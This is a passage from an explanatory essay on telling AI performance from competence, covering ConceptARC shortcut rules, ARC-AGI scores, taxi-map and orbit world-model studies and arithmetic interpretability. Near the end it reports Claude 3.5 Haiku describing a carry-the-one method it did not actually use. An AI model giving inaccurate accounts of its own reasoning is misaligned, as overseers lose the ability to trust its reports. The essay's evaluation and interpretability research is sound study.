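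De Wynter also examined how often researchers take human-like traits for granted. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, his sample contained 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026, filtered with the help of GPT-5.2. (Tom's Hardware gives the number as 337.) In 57% of them, researchers assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits, and in 36% they concluded that models do. Only 47 papers were about such traits, and 77% of those supported the claim that models have them. De Wynter considers it circular to assume a trait and then design an experiment to demonstrate it. If the experiment fails, he adds, we can't tell whether the assumption or the experiment was at fault.

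The 57% depends on a very broad definition of assuming something. De Wynter holds that researchers can make the assumption without stating it, and readers have objected that his instructions for sorting the papers counted a study as assuming a trait if it merely asked whether models have it. A doctor who tests a patient for measles hasn't assumed that the patient has it. But such studies can't account for the whole figure. At most 47 of the roughly 180 papers behind the 57% made human-like traits their subject. Excluding all of them would still leave more than 130, or about 42% of the sample.

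Gu and colleagues' experiment isn't circular, because it could have come out more than one way. Models could fail on the stories, and many did. A failure alone doesn't show whether the problem lies in the model or the test, but researchers can investigate that by making the bags in the stories transparent, adding reminders and testing human participants.

According to The Decoder, de Wynter recommends reporting that a model produces output Y under condition X, without attributing anything like understanding to it. This is a good rule for a single experiment. It would have stopped anyone from concluding that Llama understands false belief just because it answers "no" when asked whether Mary is aware of the mould. But people test a model on 1,147 supermarket and office stories to learn what it will do in other situations, such as when a patient has misread a label or a colleague has missed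 an email. As Queloz and Beckmann argued, a record of past answers is a poor guide to that.

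## Grid puzzles: the right answer from an unintended rule

The software engineer François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles like those in *PotARCin*, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how much it already knows. The rules therefore draw only on what people know from early childhood, such as that the world contains separate objects and that one shape can lie inside another.

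Someone who solves one puzzle about counting hasn't shown that they can count, because a different rule might give the same grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore introduces a simpler collection of puzzles, grouped by concept. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below", with ten puzzles for each and three test grids per puzzle, 480 in all. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides each grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they aren't. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that anyone who solves most of a group's puzzles probably has a rich understanding of the concept.

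People solved 91% of ConceptARC's grid puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%, with three guesses per grid, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). Two years later, the best model was about as accurate as people.

### The colour in the middle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a single line of coloured cells and the answer is a single cell. The intended rule is to give the colour in the middle of the line. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the correct answer but a different rule. Its rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by colour number, and choose the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

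Claude could sort colours by number because models usually receive these grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Red is 2, yellow is 4 and orange is 7. If the line is red, yellow, orange, the middle colour is yellow. Claude's rule also gives yellow, because each colour occurs once and 4 is the second smallest number. If we swap the first two cells, the middle colour is red, but Claude's rule still gives yellow. The digits are arbitrary labels, so their order has nothing to do with which colour is in the middle.

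Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. (An earlier version was titled *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*) They gave the 480 test grids to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model for the finished grid and the rule in words. For comparison, they used unpublished data from the 2023 study, whose participants had described their solution whenever they got a grid right.

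The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses some other idea, like Claude's rule about the second smallest number. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The table shows the results for grids given as text and models that could write and run Python code. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

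| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (one try, images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's.

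The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were shortcuts, the figure for people would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since 91% of the human rules they could classify were intended. The true gap between people and o3 is between 1 and 20 percentage points, probably towards the upper end.

People saw the grids as coloured images rather than digits, and Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts. But digits probably don't fully explain the models' shortcuts, because when o3 received images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

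Based on the published percentages, o3 with text stated the intended rule for about 275 of the 480 grids and drew 264 of those correctly, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 and drew 76 correctly, or 55%. The unintended rules fitted every example but led to a wrong answer on the next grid almost half the time. Some of those puzzles may also have been harder to draw, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of rule affected accuracy.

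### The right rule and the wrong drawing

The models did far worse when they received the puzzles as images. Without Python, none got more than 7% of the grids right. With Python, o3 reached 29.2%, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. From these scores alone, one would conclude that Claude and Gemini barely understood "inside" or "above" in a picture.

However, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it drew the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, placed an object slightly wrong or confused two colours. A person without their glasses could make the same kind of mistake: they might see that the top and bottom shapes have to go, but draw the remaining ones a column too far to the left.

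The potemkin study is a reason for caution here, because its models also stated rules correctly and then failed to apply them. But when the grids were given as text, o3 produced the right grid for 96% of the intended rules it stated, and Gemini for about 95%. Their failures with images therefore probably have more to do with reading the grid than with the concept. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude, which produced the right grid for only about 77% with text.

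Even with text, a wrong answer can have a trivial cause. Without Python, Claude's accuracy was 60.2% under the official scoring, but 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as grids with extra brackets or commas.

### Whose rule is the intended one?

Moskvichev and colleagues designed the puzzles from their own intuitions, but for 476 of the 480 grids at least one participant stated the intended rule, so the intended rules aren't just the designers' private preference. Any finite set of examples still fits more than one rule, as it did for Wittgenstein's pupil. Beger and colleagues don't consider the unintended rules mistaken, only different from the ideas ARC was meant to test.

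Some classifications are still debatable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues counted this as a shortcut, although being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is a good definition of being outside. But the rule examines only cells that touch black, so if a solid block of nine magenta cells lay outside the shape, it would turn the outer eight black and leave the middle one magenta. Four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules and agreed with one another about 85% of the time.

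People also follow rules they can't state. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball" without being able to explain why. A participant may see the answer to a puzzle but describe the rule vaguely, which could account for some of the human rules that the researchers couldn't classify.

A model, for its part, may state a rule that it didn't follow. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and with text it did in 92% to 98% of cases. This shows that the two are consistent, but not that the rule produced the grid. About 23 of o3's correct grids came with a rule that didn't even fit the examples, so o3 must have arrived at them some other way, or by luck. (Whether a model's account of its own method is true is easier to investigate with addition, where researchers have looked inside the model.)

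The stated rules were also less stable than the answers. When o3 attempted 48 of the grids three times each, its answers were all right or all wrong on 81% of them, but its rules fell into the same class all three times on only 54% of the grids where they could be compared. We therefore shouldn't treat a rule that a model states once as its settled concept, because it might state a different one on another attempt.

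### Choosing grids that separate the rules

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by using additional grids rather than words, especially grids where the intended rule and a plausible shortcut give different answers, such as the line with its first two cells swapped.

Adding more test grids may not expose an unintended rule. In one puzzle, the solver has to identify which overlapping shape is at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one underneath. According to Beger and colleagues, it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids.

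But Claude's rule gives the wrong answer when a hollow square frame, five cells wide and one cell thick, lies on a solid square seven cells wide. The frame has 16 cells in a 5-by-5 area, a density of 0.64. The solid square has 49 − 16 = 33 visible cells in a 7-by-7 area, a density of 0.67. The rule would put the frame at the bottom because its density is lower, although the frame is on top.

Another approach is to change something that shouldn't affect the answer. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. On the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They conclude that training had fitted the model too closely to the digits. This is plausible, but part of the drop may have nothing to do with concepts, because a page of punctuation may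 also be harder to read.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. They tested downloadable models, not the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. So for 70% of the puzzles, the model seemed to have found the rule on some grids but not on others.

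As in *PotARCin*, part of the drop from 93% to 23% comes from occasional slips adding up. But another result from Mondorf and colleagues suggests that incomplete rules also contributed, at least for one small network trained from scratch on these puzzles. The network solved all ten test grids for only 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and for 58% when given 24. The extra examples rule out shortcuts that happen to fit the first three.

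### The record scores of 2026

ARC's first successor, ARC-AGI-2, consists of harder grid puzzles. Its second, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the controls and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind these tests, also runs a yearly competition on puzzles and games that it keeps private.

| Test | System | Score | Conditions |
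|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% | Private puzzles, limited computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, December 2026 | 91.25% | Private puzzles, no internet access |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs, December 2026 | 72.56% | Competition entry |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | Model keeps only the notes it chooses to write |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% | Software also preserves its earlier reasoning |
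| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 100% | OpenAI model with a special set-up of the second kind |

The 2025 figure comes from ARC Prize, as do the GPT-6 Astra figures, which appear in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Fields Model score is in the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The other two figures are less reliable because they rest on a short news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

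A score of 91% on private puzzles rules out a stored list of answers, and luck is very unlikely to produce so many exact grids. The winning system must have found rules that carry over from the examples to new grids. But about a fifth of o3's correct grids came with unintended rules, and the winning system's score would be the same if a fifth of its correct grids did too. We don't know whether they did, and Beger and colleagues note that the original ARC puzzles may be more resistant to shortcuts than the simpler ones in ConceptARC.

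The scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rule out blind trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. With its earlier reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Each game also has several levels, so a mistaken idea about what a button does will often fail on a later level.

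The two scores for GPT-6 Astra are another case of performance falling short of competence. The model was the same, but under the first condition it lost any earlier reasoning that wasn't in its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used scores from different conditions.

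These scores don't establish which concepts the model uses, but Astra's notes give some indication. One records the player's coordinates and adds "empty, facing west", and others list the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. These notes are about objects and directions, which is encouraging. But ARC Prize didn't sort them into intended and unintended rules, or test whether Astra would recognise the same idea in a game that looked completely different. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

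In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to predict the guards' movements and another to compare those predictions with what happened. The first program has to predict the guards' next positions correctly, but it can do so without representing them as guards.

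## Planets and street maps: good predictions without the law or the map

A model can predict a taxi's next turn very well without having a map of the city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on taxi trips in Manhattan and then checked whether the models had learned the street map.

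The researchers took real pick-up and drop-off points and wrote each trip as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north, north-west, east. The underlying map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, but the training data contained only the lists. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. On trips outside its training data, the shortest-route model found the best route 97% of the time.

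Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full. Random choices would do worse in Manhattan, where an intersection has about two exits on average, so a random pick among eight directions would be legal only about 27% of the time. But a model could still learn which turns usually follow which others without working out where the taxi is.

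### Two routes to the same corner

A taxi that goes a block east and then a block north ends up at the same corner as one that goes north and then east, so both can make the same moves next. If they also have the same destination, a model with a map should accept the same continuations after both routes. Vafa and colleagues call this sequence compression.

Two taxis at different corners may have the same options for the next turn, but their options must differ eventually. For example, one may be able to go north three times while the other runs out of road after two blocks. A model with a map should accept "north, north, north" after a route to the first corner and reject it after a route to the second. The researchers call this sequence distinction. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The researchers base both tests on the Myhill–Nerode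 theorem, a result about formal languages from the 1950s. It implies that for any two different states of such a system, at least one continuation is possible from one state but not the other.

The researchers also tested how the model handled detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which it could still reach the destination. The table shows the scores for compression, for distinction (the share of telltale continuations that the model got right) and for trips with and without detours.

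| Trained on | Compression | Distinction | Valid trips, no detours | Detours at 10% of moves | Detours at 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Replacing just 1% of the moves reduced the shortest-route model's success from 99% to 69%. A driver with a map can get around a closed street, but someone who has only memorised the usual routes may not know how to continue. The random-walk model did much better, although replacing 75% of its moves with the legal turns it gave the lowest probability reduced its success to 51%.

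Vafa and colleagues then had the random-walk model generate 6,400 trips and used a program to draw the map the trips implied. The program kept to the real streets wherever the trips allowed. The resulting map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross other streets. In the Harvard Gazette, Vafa says the model in effect had one map when it turned right and a completely different one when it turned left.

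A few random mistakes could also spoil a map, so the researchers added random errors to correct trips, at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from these trips was much closer to the real one than the model's map was. The researchers concluded that the model wasn't just making occasional mistakes in using a correct map.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's activations at least 90% of the time. For 89% of the streets tested, they could also recover which intersection a given turn leads to. Beckmann and Queloz also wrote the paper that defines understanding as having a mental model.

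To check that the model uses this information, the researchers chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the model's activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would be right at the other intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections.

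Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets to the model losing track of which intersection the taxi is at. The model's patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, and when the pattern for the current intersection sometimes weakens, another can dominate. The model then proposes a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly on trips unlike those in training. The test trips started a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with nine in training. Because the model's mistakes cluster late in long trips, random errors are a poor substitute for them.

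The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes in which both routes led to the same intersection. The model's activations identified the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, as the trip continued into unfamiliar territory.

This model did have a coherent map, but its failures were real: it tended to lose track of its position on long trips. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, success in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

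The original explanation fits the other two models better. In the shortest-route model, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections and recover 24% of the streets. Vafa and colleagues' behavioural tests had already shown that the random-walk model was by far the best of the three. Those tests were better at identifying which model would fail on a detour than at explaining why.

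### What Newton could do that Kepler couldn't

Vafa's next experiment replaced taxis with planets. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from his laws, but he could also use them to explain the tides and the fall of an apple, about which the ellipses tell us nothing.

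Suppose we want to know whether an astronomer knows only Kepler's ellipses or also knows Newton's law of gravitation, and we consider the two equally likely. If she correctly predicts where Mars will be tomorrow, the odds stay at 1 to 1, even after a thousand such questions, because either theory would have given her the answer. Then we ask how the sun's pull on Mars would change if Mars were twice as far away. Under Newton's law, it would fall to a quarter. If someone who knew only the ellipses had a one-in-ten chance of guessing this, a single correct answer raises the odds that she knows Newton's law to 10 to 1.

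Transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do a different task that depends on the same concept, is therefore stronger evidence than more success on the first task. More questions of the old kind can only rule out rules that fail on such questions. The question about 2.5 seconds separated EQUATION from LOOK-UP for the same reason.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and learned to predict the next positions very accurately. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet hasn't moved.

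The researchers then asked what the model had learned about the planets' state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newtonian mechanics, the state determines everything that happens next. Their method, the inductive bias probe, is named after the tendency of a learning system to prefer some rules over others when the data fit many. It works like this:

1. Choose a simple function of the state at random, and calculate its value for 100 examples.
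2. Retrain a copy of the model on these 100 values.
3. Record what the copy predicts for examples it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this with 100 different functions, starting from the original model each time.
5. Compare the predictions across all the copies. Examples in similar states should consistently get similar predictions, and examples in different states should not.

The probe measures what the copies have in common. Many functions fit 100 examples, so no single copy has to find the "right" one.

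The idea is easier to see with a token that moves along a row of five squares. It starts on square 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on square 2. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random and retrain the model on a few sequences with their labels. If the model keeps track of the square, it should give these two sequences the same label, whatever the label is. There are two scores:

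respecting state = probability of the same label, if the squares are the same

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same label, if the squares are different

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that always proposed legal moves along the row scored only 0.48 on one and 0.68 on the other.

The orbit model also did badly. It often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

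### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the orbit model to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it the true forces at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran this on five different samples of the model's predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

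F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". By this formula, the distance to the sun makes no difference to its pull. A comparison system that received the true state yielded Newton's law every time.

The researchers say the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no law. All five samples came from the same retrained model, so the odd formulas may only show that no short formula described its predictions, though the model still clearly failed to find Newton's law.

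A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could calculate the force on it from its positions alone. To keep the task fair, the researchers scaled each planet's forces in our solar system so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger test, they included two points with known forces from every test orbit in the retraining data. With one such point and Newton's law, a physicist could work out all the other forces in that orbit. The transformer's task was harder because it had to absorb those values into its weights and couldn't look them up when making its predictions.

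The best answer to the objection is a further experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. Both bodies then move visibly, and their paths do reveal their masses. The formula this time was

F ∝ m₁ / eʳ

with e ≈ 2.72. Each extra unit of distance divides this force by 2.72, however far apart the bodies already are. Under Newton's law, going from 1 unit to 2 divides the force by 4, but going from 10 to 11 divides it by only 1.21.

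### Does predicting an orbit require forces?

The model never needed forces, since an ellipse predicts a planet's next position perfectly well. This doesn't count against Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. They wanted to know whether learning to predict is enough to uncover the law behind the data, and the fact that a system can predict well without the law is a good reason to think that learning to predict isn't enough.

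Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show that the result depends heavily on the details of the task. They first blame the way the original model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered intervals and treated each as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a system that represents distances badly can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

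Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to make the models more stable. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100, its activations contained the measurements of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely, which is closer to Kepler's account of orbits. With only two, this was reversed, which is closer to Newton's account.

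A calculation shows why a short history makes the force useful. If a planet kept going in a straight line, its next position would be its current position plus the step it has just taken. The sun's pull bends the path, so for short time steps

next ≈ current + (current − previous) + a × t²

where t is the time step and a is the acceleration, which equals force divided by mass. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), in units that make the acceleration 1, with a time step of 0.2. The planet was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). In a straight line it would go to (1.02, 0.20). The pull towards the sun shifts it by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to (0.98, 0.20), which is where the planet really goes. With only two positions to work from, a model needs this correction. With 100, it can fit an ellipse instead.

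The model with the long history also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two models by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that represented force less precisely.

Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can represent Newtonian forces without anyone building in the law, but their result doesn't overturn the orbit study. They relied on probes of the activations and didn't test whether their models could use the forces for a new task. The sun also had the same mass in all their simulations, so a model only had to learn how force depends on distance.

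Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested learning from a few known forces, 25 per orbit. They found that extra training on how a planet's representation changes over time could help, and that some of the improvement in predicting the force's direction carried over to orbits with a different shape or a star of different mass. But a better estimate of acceleration at one moment didn't necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. A model trained on planets, like one trained on taxi rides, can therefore represent the right quantity without using it well.

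### When the retraining is at fault

A failure after retraining may reflect the retraining rather than what the model had learned beforehand. For example, Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a model on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The model never received the cities' coordinates, but its activations came to contain a recognisable world map. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and retrained the model on questions about them.

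After retraining on questions about angles, the model could also use the invented cities in the other kinds of question, but after retraining on distances it could use them only for distances. Both cases started from the same model with the same map, so a researcher who tried only the distance questions might have concluded that the model had no general map. Park was adding new places and not new quantities such as force, but his result is a good reason to try several kinds of retraining before attributing a failure to the model.

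Vafa and colleagues' results for the board game Othello raise a related doubt. A transformer trained on Othello games did no better on the probe than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and did worse at telling different boards apart. But when the researchers retrained both models to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the one trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other. Despite its poor probe scores, it had evidently learned something about the board that was useful for a new task.

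Their explanation is that the model groups boards by which moves are legal. When they retrained a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right. Across the five types of network they tested, those that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on new questions about the board. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, similarly report that models with better internal representations of a Rubik's Cube gained more from later training on solving it.

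Successful transfer is therefore more informative than failed transfer. If the orbit model had produced Newton's law from a few examples, that would have been hard to explain unless it had learned something like the law. Its failure has several possible explanations, including the tokens, the retraining, and the fact that it could predict orbits without using forces.

### What about general language models?

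The taxi and orbit models are small and were trained for one purpose, on data that included no physics books or street maps. Their failures are evidence about what a model can learn by predicting one kind of sequence, and only indirect evidence about chatbots.

In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested general models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to place everyone, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on the compression test. For example, "Ann is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "Ben is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3", so any further statement that is possible after one is possible after the other. GPT-4 did not reliably recognise when two puzzles were in the same state.

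The 2025 study gave a version of the force task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed a planet's positions at 450 times and ten numbers labelled "outcome", and the models had to predict the other outcomes. They were told that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but not that the outcomes were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to them were simpler than those for the orbit model, but they also suggested that the three models had not applied Newton's law.

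In the researchers' sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Its squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3. At the last time it is at (−20.28, −15.66), and the squared distance is about 656.5. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can calculate the last outcome as

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

and then check the law against the other known values. Text about Newton's law is plentiful in the training data of all three models, so they could presumably have stated it if asked. As in the potemkin study, being able to state a rule didn't ensure that they used it where it applied.

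The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models had to guess what the numbers measured and then write out hundreds of values in one answer, a task for which a person would want a calculator. The sample was also small, with only five solar systems. A newer model that can run code could quickly try formulas on the ten known values, but none of the replies from 2026 repeated the test with a leading general model.

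Vafa has also given an example of general models doing well. He told the Harvard Gazette that they give the correct order when asked how to stack things to balance a marble on a beach ball on a stove pot on grass, although this exact question presumably wasn't in their training data. But the question, as quoted, already includes the order.

A better test would be to simulate planets in an invented universe where gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, and ask a model for the forces. A model that recited Newton's formula would get them wrong, but one that understood how forces bend a planet's path could work out the new law from the orbits.

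## Addition: how a model adds and how it says it adds

A model can describe a method correctly without having used it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. Asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method taught in schools. But the researchers, who work at Anthropic and can inspect the model's activations, found that it had used a different method.

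Claude had worked on the sum along two main routes at once. One route estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. Claude needed both routes to get the answer, but the estimate could be quite rough, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate favours every number from 88 to 97, for example, the only one that fits is 95.

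### How the researchers found the routes

A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of Claude's network with 30 million features, each of which is inactive most of the time and often corresponds to something a person can describe. To see what a feature does in arithmetic, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and marked on a grid which sums activated the feature. A feature for "the total is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, because sums with similar totals lie along a diagonal. A feature for "6 plus 9" appears as regularly spaced dots at 6 + 9, 16 + 9, 16 + 19 and so on.

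The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the strongest connections as a diagram. The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the strength of the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route shut down, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Only the last digit was wrong in both answers, as we would expect if the two routes are separate. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate but did not change the last digit.

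In another test, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references, where no sum was written out. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, at a point where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

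The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then it misses most of what the model does. Claude may therefore have other ways of adding that they didn't detect. But the interventions show that these two routes affect the answer. They also traced the conversation in which Claude claimed to have carried the 1, and found the same features active as in the bare sum.

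### Rules of thumb and circles

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mixture, mainly in Llama models, and calls it a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each implement a simple rule, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range. Each rule is unreliable alone, but together they usually favour the right answer.

As you count up, the last digit repeats in a cycle, like the hours on a clock, with 0 following 9 as 1 follows 12. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The position on the ten-step circle gives the last digit.

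To add on a circle, one turns by the first number and then by the second. Take 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. Eight hours are 240 degrees and seven hours are 210, which makes 450. That is one full turn and another 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. A network can do this with a few multiplications, because the position after both turns follows from the two separate positions:

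cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosine of 240 degrees is −0.50 and the sine is −0.87. The cosine of 210 degrees is −0.87 and the sine is −0.50. The formulas give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. Only the position at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, has these values.

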